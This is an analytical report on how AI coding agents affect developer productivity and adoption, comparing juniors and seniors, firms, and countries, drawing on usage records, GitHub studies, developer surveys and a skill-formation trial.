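Identifying which AI agent wrote a piece of code is much easier than determining whether an agent or a person wrote it. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a classifier that identified which of five agents had opened a pull request, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 97.2%. It used features such as the layout of commit messages and the density of comments. The pull requests were already attributed to agents, so the score does not measure how well the classifier would find agents' work among people's.

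Horikawa and colleagues recommend treating signature-based counts as a lower bound on agent activity. A lower bound is not enough to compare juniors with seniors, because if one group switches signatures off more often, it will appear to use agents less than it does.

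## Usage records from coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents, and employers that buy them, have records of when each developer sent a request and, in some cases, whether the developer kept the generated code, so they do not have to guess from signatures who uses an agent. Several researchers got access to such records in 2025 and 2026, which makes it possible to check the prediction that juniors gain most from code completion and seniors from agents.

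### Who accepts an agent's code

The most direct evidence by years of experience comes from Cursor, the code editor that most developers used in METR's first trial. Cursor released an agent in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied the change in *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work* (2026). Sarkar had usage records for 86,665 developers, according to *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, an article about the paper in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership.

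Each additional 6.6 years of work experience (one standard deviation in the sample) was associated with a 6% relative increase in the rate of accepting the agent's code. For example, if the average developer accepted 50% of the agent's code, a developer with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%. The association remained after Sarkar adjusted for role, sector and seniority. With Cursor's completion feature, however, junior developers accepted more than senior developers.

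In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, Cursor's own account of the study, Schulz suggests three possible reasons why experienced developers accept more agent-written code. They may be better at using agents, for example at choosing what background information to give them. They may be more confident in judging the code, or they may work on more clearly defined tasks, which agents can finish in fewer attempts. Training could help juniors catch up if the difference is skill with agents, but if the tasks explain it, juniors with the same tasks would accept just as much.

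Some evidence suggests that skill matters. Developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before any code for each additional 6.6 years of experience, and people who planned first accepted more of the code. *Agentic Much?* (2026) summarises a separate study of 19 Cursor users, in which developers who handed the agent a whole task succeeded less often than those who split it into parts. But people may also plan more when a task is clear enough to plan, so differences between tasks could still explain these results.

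### Why acceptance is not productivity

The acceptance rate depends on what the developer asked for, how well the agent did it and how strictly the developer judged the result. A careful reviewer may reject more code and end up with a better program. In Sarkar's data, designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, a slightly larger gap than the one between two developers thirteen years apart in experience. Designers may ask for simpler things or be less able to see what is wrong with the answer, so their higher rate is weak evidence of programming skill.

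The acceptance rate also doesn't measure how much code developers accept. If a junior sends the agent 100 requests and accepts 50% of the results, while a senior sends 60 and accepts 53%, the junior accepts 50 pieces of code and the senior about 32. Developers can later rewrite or delete code they accepted. And a developer who asks an agent to explain code may learn a lot without accepting any. Less experienced developers asked for such explanations slightly more often.

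*Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026) cites an earlier study of Copilot in which the acceptance rate was the strongest predictor of self-reported productivity, with the largest gains among junior developers. Such self-reports may be unreliable, since developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Senior developers tend to have high standards for code. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) observed 13 experienced developers working with agents and surveyed 99. Of those surveyed, 67 mentioned qualities they wanted in the software, above all correctness and readability. If seniors are harder to please and still accept more, as Sarkar found, they are probably getting better code from the agent. This is a reasonable inference about the code, but it is not a measurement of output.

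Sarkar measured output separately, by comparing 24 organisations that already used Cursor when the agent arrived with 8 that did not use it during the study. After the agent became the default, the first group merged 39% more pull requests per week, relative to the trend in the second. Schulz adds that the average size of merged pull requests did not change significantly, so developers do not appear to have split the same work into smaller pieces. They also did not undo merged changes significantly more often.

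The comparison group has only eight organisations. If one of them had merged 40% fewer pull requests for unrelated reasons, the group's average would have dropped by 5%, and the agent's apparent effect would have risen by at least five points. The organisations in the first group had also chosen Cursor, and may have been growing faster anyway. Most importantly for the gap between juniors and seniors, the 39% effect was measured across whole organisations, so it could come mostly from seniors who used the agent well or mostly from juniors who used it a lot.

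### Three generations of tools on GitHub

Demirer and colleagues measure the output of more than 100,000 individual developers across code completion, supervised agents and agents that work alone. They use Microsoft's internal records for GitHub's own tools and public traces of use for rival tools. They count a developer as a Claude Code user from the developer's first change to a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for the tool, and as a Codex user from the first pull request that Codex opened for them.

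Each adopter is matched with a developer from a year earlier who had never adopted any of the tools, opened a pull request at the same time of year, and had made about as many commits in the preceding eleven weeks. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI in private projects.

About half a year after adoption, supervised agents had raised commits by 109%, compared with 36% for code completion. Agents that work alone added commits equal to another 34% of the developer's previous output. Demirer and colleagues add these up to get cumulative gains of roughly 40% for completion, 140% with supervised agents added, and 180% with all three. However, the estimates come from different groups of developers. Those who took up completion in 2022 averaged about 18 commits a week beforehand, while those who took up agents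 in 2025 averaged about 6. The 180% is therefore what a developer would gain by adopting all three in turn, provided that the gains do not overlap and do not depend on the kind of developer who adopts each tool.

To check whether busy periods explain the gains, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect. Docker, which packages a program so that it runs on any computer, was associated with 23% more commits. They treat this as an upper limit on the bias, because some of the increase may be a real benefit of Docker. The 23% is much smaller than the 109% gain for supervised agents, but it is large relative to the 36% gain for completion, for which the company trials provide better evidence.

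The gains also depend on when they are measured. Among people who started using Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect steadied during the summer of 2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released its Opus 4.5 model in late November. Demirer and colleagues attribute the increase more to better models than to practice. Estimates from 2025 may therefore be too low for the tools of late 2026.

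### Less active developers gained most

Developers are split only by the average of their own and their partners' commits before adoption. Using the average reduces the problem of developers who just had a few slow months and then recovered.

| Earlier activity | Code completion | Supervised agents | Agents that work alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +85% | +217% | +105% |
| Second quarter | +26% | +113% | +35% |
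| Third quarter | +21% | +79% | +17% |
| Most active quarter | +21% | +62% | +7% |

As with code completion, the least active developers gained the largest percentage from agents, and by a wider margin than with completion. With supervised agents, they went from 0.4 commits a week to about 1.3, while the most active went from 20.7 to about 33.5. The ratio between the two groups fell by half, from 52 to 26, whereas completion had reduced it by only a third. The absolute gap grew from 20 commits a week to 32.

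The four groups gained 118% on average, but their combined output rose by only about 70%. Most of the additional code came from people who were already busy.

The least active developers are not necessarily juniors. They could include a principal engineer who works only in private projects or a manager who codes at weekends. Activity is an especially poor guide to experience among Claude Code users, because Demirer and colleagues looked for them in projects whose owners had joined GitHub before 2020. Most of the users they found had probably been on GitHub for five years or more, and hardly any would have been new to it.

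Newcomers could appear among the users of Codex or of Copilot's agent, but everyone in the pool of partners had been on GitHub since before 2020. A beginner who is learning fast would therefore be matched with a partner whose output is fairly steady, and ordinary learning could look like an effect of the agent. On average, the output of adopters and partners moved in parallel before adoption, which supports the comparison for the group as a whole but less so for its newest members.

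### From lines of code to releases

Agents, like code completion, increase the amount of code written more than the amount of software released. Supervised agents raised lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Across all three kinds of tool, the cumulative gain is 180% in commits and about 30% in releases.

To measure how much human work limits the gains, Demirer and colleagues apply the weak-link formula to each step in turn. The weight on the previous step's output is now θ, the percentage by which a step's output rises when the previous step's output rises by 1%. Starting from the 228% rise in lines of code among users of completion, they apply the formula five times and find that a θ of about 0.75 and an elasticity σ of about 0.25 best match the gains they observed at the later steps.

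The table compares the observed gains with those calculated from the formula. For supervised agents, the formula gives the gain that would have occurred if the agents had sped up only the writing of code.

| Step | Completion, observed | Completion, formula | Supervised agents, observed | Supervised agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
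| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

The formula fits completion fairly well. It implies that even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only 9.5%, compared with 9.1% from the 228% increase in code that completion delivered. Agents raised files, commits and pull requests by about three times as much as the formula predicts, which suggests that they also help with later steps, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer.

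The elasticity is a rough estimate. It is based on code completion alone, and the calculation assumes that every step has the same θ and σ and that people do not shift their time to bottleneck steps. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. The figure for releases is also uncertain, since only about a quarter of completion users had released anything beforehand and could be included. Its confidence interval runs from 2% to 18%.

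App store data show a similar pattern among users. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months stayed flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Some of these apps probably come from people who could not have made one before. The developer-level estimates leave out anyone with no record of earlier work, so they would not count these people's first apps as a gain.

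### What happens inside companies

Public projects include many hobbyists, so records from firms are a useful check. Chen and Stratton obtained data on 718 firms from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. The data link code on GitHub to the firms' task trackers. Coding agents raised pull requests by 23%, lines of code by 30% and commits by 20%.

Chen and Stratton measure finished work by counting resolved issues, which a firm closes once the code is in use, and completed "epics", which are whole features or projects. Both rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Bigger issues could have hidden a real gain, so Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time did not change. Code review appears to have held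 the firms back. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for revision.

A gain of up to 12% in finished work would still be worth a lot to most firms, so Chen and Stratton's estimate does not show that agents achieved nothing. It may also be consistent with the 20% rise in releases on GitHub, because it covers every engineer in a firm that adopted agents, including those who did not use one. If half of a firm's engineers used agents and each finished 20% more, the firm would finish 10% more, which is within the estimate's range.

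These estimates combine juniors and seniors, but the longer reviews probably cost seniors most, since they usually do much of the reviewing.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), who all work for Microsoft, followed tens of thousands of individual engineers at the company as it introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that developers run by typing instructions in a text window. Between January and April 2026, adopters merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain did not fade over the four months. The engineers already had completion, chat and an agent inside their editors, so the 24% is in addition to any gain from those tools.

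Unlike public data, the Microsoft records show which engineers could have used the tool but did not. Among engineers with access only to Copilot CLI, colleagues' use of it was the strongest predictor of whether they tried it. The odds of trying it were 82% higher if an engineer's manager used it. Job level and years at the company were the weakest of the five kinds of predictor that Murphy-Hill and colleagues tested. Engineers who had opened two or more pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying it than those who had opened none, and only this group was also more likely to keep using it.

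If that holds elsewhere, the people with the largest percentage gains on GitHub are the least likely to adopt. The GitHub estimates cover only adopters, so part of the narrowing they show would not occur across a whole workforce.

### How core and peripheral developers supervise agents

Pull request records show more about what people do with an agent's work. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) examines 9,427 closed pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, Copilot, Codex or Cursor by August 2025. It classes 390 of the developers as core and 1,311 as peripheral, based on the share of a project's pull requests each had written or reviewed.

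Core and peripheral developers used agents about equally often, although some peripheral developers used them far more than anyone else. Peripheral developers delegated bug fixes, new features, documentation and tests in roughly equal measure, while core developers mostly delegated documentation and tests. Core developers were also slightly more involved in reviewing, and more of them waited for the project's automatic checks to pass before merging. Peripheral developers were more likely to merge without running any checks. The kind of work doesn't explain this difference, since core developers delegated more documentation, which needs the least testing.

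Both groups supervised the agents lightly. Developers changed nothing in about 74% of the agents' pull requests before accepting them, and only 22% of the accepted ones received any review comments. Acceptance here applies to a finished contribution, unlike in Sarkar's measure, but it raises the same doubt. A merged pull request that nobody tested counts as much as one that passed every check, so a simple count of merged pull requests favours the developers who check least.

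"Peripheral" does not mean "junior" here either. Cynthia and colleagues removed everyone who had not opened a pull request before 2025, which excludes true newcomers. Their score is also a share of the project's work, so someone who handled 60 of a small project's 100 pull requests scores 0.6, while a maintainer who handled 2,000 of 20,000 scores 0.1 and could count as peripheral.

Lighter checking might make code harder to maintain later. *Agentic Much?* describes a difference-in-differences study of public projects that adopted Cursor. Output rose in the first two months, while code complexity and the number of warnings from automatic code checkers kept growing. Sarkar found no rise in undone changes over six months, but the two results are compatible because developers undo changes that break something, and code can grow more complex without breaking.

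### How the results fit together

If an occasional contributor who used to make a commit every two or three weeks now also keeps one agent-written change a week, that person's commits have risen by about 250%. If a senior developer who made 20 commits a week now also keeps ten agent-written changes a week, the increase is 50%. The senior may well accept 56% of the agent's code and the occasional contributor 50%. In that case, acceptance rises with experience, as Sarkar found, and the less active developer has the larger percentage gain in commits, as Demirer and colleagues found. If all the additional changes wait for the same few reviewers, the firm finishes hardly more work than before, which is close to what Chen and Stratton observed.

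Of the three results, only acceptance is tied to years of work. It supports the theory that experience helps people direct agents, but the difference is small. A developer would need about 13 more years of work to accept 12% more of the agent's code, and a junior could outweigh that by sending a few more requests. The commit figures show a much larger difference in the opposite direction, but it is between busy and less busy people rather than between juniors and seniors.

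Neither can replace a measure of each person's finished work, which is hard to construct once agents are involved. If a junior developer hands an issue to an agent and a senior developer corrects the result, the finished feature is not the work of either developer alone.

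## Surveys and usage records: who uses AI to code, by experience and by country

Cursor's and Microsoft's records cover people who already have an AI tool. Surveys also reach people who don't use AI, people who are still learning to program, and developers in many more countries, but they rely on what respondents remember and are willing to admit. Researchers can't determine how AI affects output from usage figures alone.

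### Juniors use AI more often

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys developers every year. More than 33,000 people answered the question about AI use in its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025), and the site published the answers grouped by years of work experience.

| | Still learning to code | 1–5 years | 5–10 years | Over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools daily | 40% | 56% | 53% | 47% |
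| Use AI tools at all | 73% | 85% | 83% | 78% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI's output | 37% | 34% | 33% | 31% |
| Highly distrust it | 20% | 18% | 20% | 21% |

Among people with jobs, daily AI use falls as experience rises. The *Science* study found the same pattern by examining code rather than surveying people, so the pattern is unlikely to be an artifact of either method. People who are still learning use AI less often than any working group, perhaps because many of them don't program every day. A student who codes one weekend a month and lets AI write most of the code would count as a light user in this survey and a heavy user in the *Science* data.

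A smaller survey in February 2026, which Stack Overflow designed with OpenAI, found the same order but higher daily use. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 68% of early-career developers used AI at work every day, compared with 59% of mid-career and 56% of experienced developers. The gap between early-career and experienced developers was 12 percentage points, up from 8. But fewer than 900 people answered. If the groups were in the same proportions as in 2025, the 95% confidence interval for the newer gap is about 4 to 20 points, so early-career developers were still ahead but their lead may not have changed.

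Trust varies less with experience than use does. In 2025, the most experienced developers were only three percentage points less likely than early-career developers to trust AI's accuracy. They were more likely to say that they didn't use AI for complex tasks or didn't know how well it handled them (18% against 12%). A developer who distrusts AI may still use it daily and check everything it produces. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the most common answer about trust, at 48%, was that respondents trust AI when they can easily verify its output. If seniors can verify more kinds of code than juniors, they can use AI for more of their work than juniors who gave the same answer.

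### Seniors hand more of their code to agents

Nearly all of the 2025 figures describe a time when agents were uncommon. That year, 31% of respondents used them at work, and 14% did so daily. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that those shares had risen to 59% and 37% by April 2026, in a survey of 1,100 people. It breaks down use by job title instead of experience. Software architects, who design systems and have usually worked for many years, were the most likely to use agents daily, at 52%, compared with 40% of full-stack developers, who work on both the visible and hidden parts of a website, and 38% of students. However, 71% of students used agents at least occasionally, compared with 59% of full-stack developers.

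JetBrains, a company that makes code editors, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026 for *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). It asked about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, they said agents had written 47% of it, they had written 38% with some help from AI, and they had written 27% alone. These shares add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges such as 21% to 40%. Scaled down to a total of 100%, the agents' share is about 42%.

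About a quarter of senior developers let agents write more than 80% of their code. The share was smaller among juniors, who more often wrote code themselves with AI's help. The difference is probably modest, because the share across all developers was about 22%. If seniors made up half of the respondents, the share among everyone else would be about 19%.

*The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a summary of the State of AI 2026 survey, reports that developers with fewer years of experience rely on AI more. This seems to contradict the finding above, but both could be true. Suppose agents write 40% of a junior's code and the junior writes another 45% with AI's help, while agents write 50% of a senior's code and the senior writes another 20% with AI's help. AI then contributes to 85% of the junior's code but only 70% of the senior's, even though the senior delegates more to agents.

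The usage records fit this account. Sarkar found that seniors accepted more of the code from Cursor's agent, while juniors accepted more from its completion feature. At Microsoft, neither job level nor years at the company strongly predicted who tried the new agents. Juniors therefore still use AI more often, but seniors probably now hand over whole tasks slightly more often than juniors do.

As with acceptance rates, a larger share doesn't mean more AI-written code, because a senior who spends most of the week in reviews and meetings may produce much less code in total than a junior.

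Juniors and seniors may also differ in how they instruct AI. Felder, Eisenreich and colleagues (2026) surveyed 109 developers, nearly all in Germany, between April and August 2025 for *Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the German Software Engineering Industry*. Among juniors (under five years of experience), 78% said very specific instructions worked well, compared with 39% of seniors (over fifteen years). The difference is statistically significant, although the sample had only about 22 juniors and 28 seniors. Felder and colleagues suggest that seniors see the limits of the model's reasoning more clearly. Seniors may also ask for harder things, for which careful instructions aren't enough. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it didn't give everyone the same task.

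### People who hide their use, and people who never see the survey

Developers may understate how much they use AI, especially at work, because they fear that colleagues will think less of them. Daniotti and colleagues cite two studies of this problem as a reason to measure code directly. Underreporting could distort the comparison by experience if juniors have more to fear. One developer in the German survey worried that it was becoming hard to tell smart people from those who "use AI to appear smart", a suspicion that probably falls mostly on people without a track record. If, for example, one in five juniors who use AI daily denied it, and one in twenty seniors did, the true shares of daily users would be about 70% of juniors and 50% of seniors, rather than the reported 56% and 47%.

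Developers may now feel pressure to say they use AI. Many employers want their staff to use it, and 79% of respondents in Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) wanted to improve their AI skills. Someone who kept quiet about ChatGPT in 2023 may overstate their use of agents in 2026. Part of the growth in reported AI use could therefore come from greater willingness to admit to it.

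Stack Overflow's respondents are also not a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that the company promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent visitors are the most likely to see it. The survey probably understates AI use, because AI has replaced many visits to the site. In the 2026 survey, 64% said they visited less for simple questions. AI use may be understated more for juniors, because those who use AI most may be the least likely to answer. In the February survey, 36% of early-career developers turned to AI first when learning something, compared with 29% of experienced developers, who slightly preferred technical documentation.

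Comparisons over time also need care because Stack Overflow changed its questions in 2026. The share of respondents using AI rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Those surveys asked about AI in the "development process", but in 2026 Stack Overflow asked about AI tools or agents at work, and respondents ticked the kinds of tool they used. Stack Overflow also reports that 87% of developers now have some trust in AI, compared with about a third a year earlier, but the 87% includes people who trust it only for low-risk tasks, an option missing from the 2025 question.

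### AI-written Python in six countries

The *Science* study provides the most comparable figures across countries because it applies one classifier to Python code in all six. The table gives the share of Python functions that AI wrote at the end of 2024, as reported by the Complexity Science Hub. The last column shows how much commits would have risen in each country if its developers had gained as much from the same level of AI use as Americans, whose commits rose 3.6% at a share of 29%.

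| Country | Share written by AI | Implied rise in commits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 29% | 3.6% |
| France | 24% | 3.0% |
| Germany | 23% | 2.9% |
| India | 20% | 2.5% |
| Russia | 15% | 1.9% |
| China | 12% | 1.5% |

Developers in all six countries used almost no AI to write code in 2020. The United States took the lead early and kept it, with France and Germany following. India lagged at first, then caught up rapidly from 2023. Use grew more slowly in Russia and China. Daniotti and colleagues describe the American lead as shrinking by the end of 2024.

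The American share rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% at the end of 2024, or roughly 8 to 12 points a year. At that pace, India was about a year behind the United States, and China was one and a half to two years behind. These delays are rough estimates because the American share rose in jumps.

The American figures come from 100,097 developers, and those for each other country from 2,000 developers per year. If 500 of those 2,000 wrote new Python functions in the last quarter of 2024, and the AI share varied between them with a standard deviation of 30 points, the margin of error on a country's share would be about 2.6 points either way. The sample would then be too small to rank France above Germany and barely large enough to separate Germany from India, but the nine-point gap between India and the United States would be far too large to be due to chance.

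Differences in experience between the national samples could also affect the ranking. In the United States, the share of code written with AI was about ten percentage points higher among newcomers to GitHub than among the longest-standing users. If newcomers made up 60% of the Indian sample and 30% of the French one, that alone would raise India's share by about three points relative to France's. Indian developers would then trail French developers of the same experience by more than the four points in the table.

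Developers who publish Python on GitHub are also not typical of all developers. In India, they may have more in common with open-source contributors in California than with the many Indian programmers who maintain clients' business systems and never publish code.

### East Asia moves ahead in 2026

JetBrains' survey ranks countries differently from the *Science* study. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of professional developers said agents wrote more than 80% of their code, compared with about 16% in Europe and the UK. In the *Science* study, China had the lowest share of the six countries, and Germany and France were close to the top.

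Some of this change is probably real, since a year and a half of fast progress separates the two sets of data. But the two studies also measure different things. The *Science* data cover any AI-written Python in public projects, while JetBrains asked about code that agents had written for work, in any language. JetBrains also reports how many developers passed a threshold, rather than an average. If three developers in ten let agents write 90% of their code and the other seven let them write 30%, the average is 48%. The average would be the same if every developer let agents write 48%, but nobody would pass the threshold.

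Countries no longer differ much in whether developers use AI coding agents. Bogdanov's *AI Coding Agents* reports from the same JetBrains survey that 90% of professional developers used them at least weekly and 68% used them daily. With a global average that high, no country with many developers can be far behind. The remaining differences are mostly in how heavily developers use them, where East Asia and Europe still differ by about two to one. The American lead of 2024 may well have shrunk, but the two studies don't show that the overall spread between countries has.

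Surveys and analyses of code already gave conflicting results in 2024. Felder and colleagues cite a GitHub survey that found lower adoption of AI tools among developers in Germany than in India, Brazil or the United States, but the *Science* study found slightly more AI-written code in Germany than in India. A country can have many developers who use AI occasionally but little AI-written code, or the reverse.

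### Income and the price of tools

The United States, the richest of the six countries in the *Science* study, has the highest share of AI-written code, and France and Germany come next. India is by far the poorest of the six but is ahead of Russia and China, where developers face restrictions on access. Without Russia and China, use rises with income, but that leaves only four countries, and India's share is already more than two-thirds of the American share. JetBrains' results don't follow income either, because China is poorer than most of western Europe but has about twice the share of heavy agent users. Daniotti and colleagues call for a study of countries at more income levels.

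Income is likely to matter because suppliers often charge similar prices everywhere. An American developer who earns $120,000 a year, or about $60 an hour, recovers the cost of a $100-a-month agent subscription if the agent saves 1.7 hours a month. For a developer who earns $15,000 a year, about the median among the freelancers in the Upwork trial, the agent has to save more than 13 hours. Copilot's original price of $10 a month was only a little over one hour's pay for the lower earner. Income may therefore affect the use of agents more than it affected the use of code completion.

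Cost seems to be becoming less of a barrier. In 2025, 53% of respondents told Stack Overflow that the cost of some agent platforms was a barrier, compared with 38% in the smaller survey of April 2026. Those figures combine all countries, though, and many respondents have employers who pay for their tools. The price matters most to freelancers, students and people at small firms, and it doesn't affect an Indian programmer whose American client pays for the agent.

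### Blocked suppliers, censorship and Chinese models

OpenAI and Anthropic block access from China and Russia, and censorship within the two countries also limits use. Daniotti and colleagues give both as possible reasons for the low shares there. Many people get around the restrictions with a VPN, but this takes effort and can fail in the middle of a working day. A provider can also close an account when it discovers where the user is.

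Access to AI tools would explain why India is ahead of two richer countries. Indian developers faced no official barriers to using ChatGPT and Copilot once the tools were good enough to be worth using.

If blocked access was the main obstacle in China, Chinese use should have risen quickly once good domestic models appeared. Wachs predicted this when the *Science* study came out, pointing to models that the Chinese company DeepSeek released after the study's data ended. Developers can also run DeepSeek's models on their own computers, so foreign suppliers cannot cut them off. The 2026 figures for China fit the prediction. But Japan and South Korea have similar shares of heavy users, and their developers never faced these blocks, so access cannot fully explain East Asia's lead.

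Russia would be a useful comparison because it faced the same foreign blocks without a domestic industry as strong as China's, but JetBrains' 2026 survey is a poor guide to it. JetBrains offered the questionnaire in ten languages in 2025, including Russian, but in 2026 it offered only eight and dropped Russian. Russians had to answer in a foreign language, and people who read English comfortably probably also find foreign AI tools easier to use.

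### Employers' rules and regulation

Employers may prohibit an AI tool even when developers can afford it and it is available in their country. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 28% agreed that their company's security or IT rules did not allow them to use agents, and 41% disagreed.

Felder and colleagues studied AI use at companies in Germany through 18 interviews. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts what companies may do with personal data, including sending it to servers abroad, and the EU's AI Act adds further duties. Interviewees at larger companies said strict policies against public AI models left them with internal tools. Smaller companies also worried about leaking their code but couldn't afford to run models themselves.

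The survey answers show the same pattern. At firms with 10 to 99 employees, 93% of respondents (14 of 15) used AI to generate code at least weekly, compared with 31% at firms with 1,000 to 9,999 employees and 50% at larger ones. The groups are small, and Felder and colleagues recruited respondents through personal contacts and LinkedIn. Small firms may also do newer work, which suits AI better. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that two countries with the same laws could differ in AI use because one has more big employers.

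Regulation alone explains little of the order in the *Science* study, since Germany and France apply the GDPR and came second and third. But that study might not show the effect of employers' rules, because people who publish open-source code aren't putting a company's secrets at risk. JetBrains asked only about code for work, where the rules apply, which could be one reason Europe does well in the *Science* study and poorly in the JetBrains survey. If so, European developers are willing to use AI but their employers are holding them back, and the gap would narrow as companies approve more tools.

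Strict rules on AI also make surveys less reliable, because employees who use a forbidden tool have a reason not to report it, even anonymously. Felder and colleagues cite interviews by Neumann and colleagues, who found that German organisations often responded to regulatory pressure with restrictive policies, without considering how people worked. European use at work may therefore be higher than Europeans report.

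### Human languages and programming languages

There is no sign that limited English is now holding back developers' use of agents in Japan, South Korea and China. In the 2026 results, developers there delegate more than Europeans, many of whom use English at work every day. Language may have slowed these countries in 2022 and 2023, because early models worked best in English. India's rapid catch-up fits this explanation, since English is common among its programmers. The survey asked how much people used agents, not how good the results were, so agents could still work less well for someone who gives instructions in Japanese.

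Programming languages make a clearer difference. JetBrains found that agents wrote 54% to 55% of the code of people who mainly use Go, JavaScript or TypeScript, which are common in web services. Developers who mainly use C and C++, the usual languages for software in cars and machines, still wrote 38% of their code by hand, the highest share of any group. A country with a large car industry would therefore use agents less than one with many web companies, even if prices, laws and habits were the same. The *Science* study avoids this problem by covering only Python, but that leaves out the languages in which much of a country's software may be written.

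### How each measure can mislead

VPNs don't affect estimates based on public code, because the classifier reads the code itself and doesn't depend on where the AI company thought the user was. But many Chinese programmers publish on Gitee, a Chinese alternative to GitHub, and Daniotti and colleagues warn that this could distort their estimate for China. The 12% figure could be too high for the country as a whole if Chinese developers on GitHub have closer ties abroad and better access to foreign models, or too low if the heaviest users of domestic tools publish on Gitee.

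The classifier may also make different mistakes in different countries, because it uses comments as well as code. Suppose it catches 90% of AI-written functions in general but only 60% of those with Chinese comments, and wrongly flags 10% of human-written functions in both cases. If the true Chinese share were 19%, researchers who corrected for errors using the 90% rate would estimate it at 12%.

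Records from a single supplier have a different weakness, which is that they reflect which products developers prefer as well as how much they use AI. Bogdanov reports that 47% of American developers used Claude Code in mid-2026, compared with 39% worldwide. Claude Code's records alone would therefore put American AI use a fifth above the world average, even if developers everywhere used AI equally and only preferred different products. In a country that Anthropic doesn't serve, AI use would appear to be close to zero.

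VPNs make this worse, because the supplier sees the country of the VPN's server. Suppose a small country has 50,000 developers and half of them use a tool. If 50,000 people in China connect through a server there, the supplier would record 75,000 users in the small country, more than its total number of developers. Small countries with good internet connections can therefore appear to have very high adoption, while the missing users hardly change the figure for a country as large as China.

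Survey results depend on which developers respond. JetBrains sets quotas for each region and weights the answers by the number of developers there, which corrects each region's share of the global average but not a skewed sample within a country. According to JetBrains (2025), the previous year's survey used respondents from outside channels as its baseline, including people who clicked on advertisements on X, Facebook, Instagram and Quora. China blocks all four sites, so unless JetBrains also recruited through Chinese sites, the Chinese developers in that group came through referrals or were using a VPN. VPN users can reach foreign AI tools more easily than most developers in China. If JetBrains recruited in the same way in 2026, its figure for China may be too high.

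### From differences in use to differences in output

Measuring how AI changes developers' output across countries would require using the same study design in each. The *Science* study comes close, but it measures use in six countries and the effect on commits only in the United States. The study of Italy's ChatGPT ban included developers in four countries, but only the Italians lost access, so it estimates the effect on them alone. Accenture's trial took place in Southeast Asia and Microsoft's mostly in the United States, but the developers in the two trials did different work.

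The implied gains in the table of six countries therefore assume that AI helps a developer in India or China as much as one in America, which nobody has tested in those countries. If it does, the 17-point difference in use would have put American developers about 2% further ahead of Chinese ones by the end of 2024. With the largest gain that Daniotti and colleagues derive from earlier experiments, 15.7% at the American level of use, American developers would have been about 9% further ahead.

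The assumption could easily be wrong. If only senior developers gain, as the American data suggest, a country with many newcomers would gain less from the same use. The hierarchy model, however, implies that agents should help the least knowledgeable developers most where human expertise is scarce.

Extending the American analysis to the other five countries would probably need new data. The American estimate depends on following the same developers as their use of AI changes. The 60,000 developers sampled in the other countries work out to 2,000 per country per year over six years, which suggests that the researchers drew different people each year. Someone who appears in only one year's sample can be followed for at most four quarters. Following the same 2,000 people per country from 2019 onwards would allow the same analysis, though the margin of error for each country would be about seven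 times as wide because the sample would be a fiftieth of the American one.

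## Learning experiments and the hiring of juniors

A narrower gap between juniors and seniors lasts only if juniors who rely on AI go on to become senior developers. Suppose a junior completes 10 tasks a month and a senior completes 20. Without AI, a junior whose output grows by 15% a year catches up in five years. Now suppose AI raises the junior to 13 tasks and the senior to 24, but the junior learns more slowly and improves by only 10% a year. The junior starts proportionally closer to the senior but needs about six and a half years to catch up.

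### Learning a new library with and without AI

In January 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial of this question, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin gave 52 developers two programming tasks that required Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None had used it before. Half could use a chat assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could write the whole solution on request. The other half worked from the written instructions without AI. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

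The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. (The paper reports a difference of 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.01). The AI group finished about two minutes faster (roughly 23 minutes against 25), which could easily be due to chance. However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

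The groups differed most on questions about debugging. People without AI made more errors while they worked and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think this taught them how the library fails.

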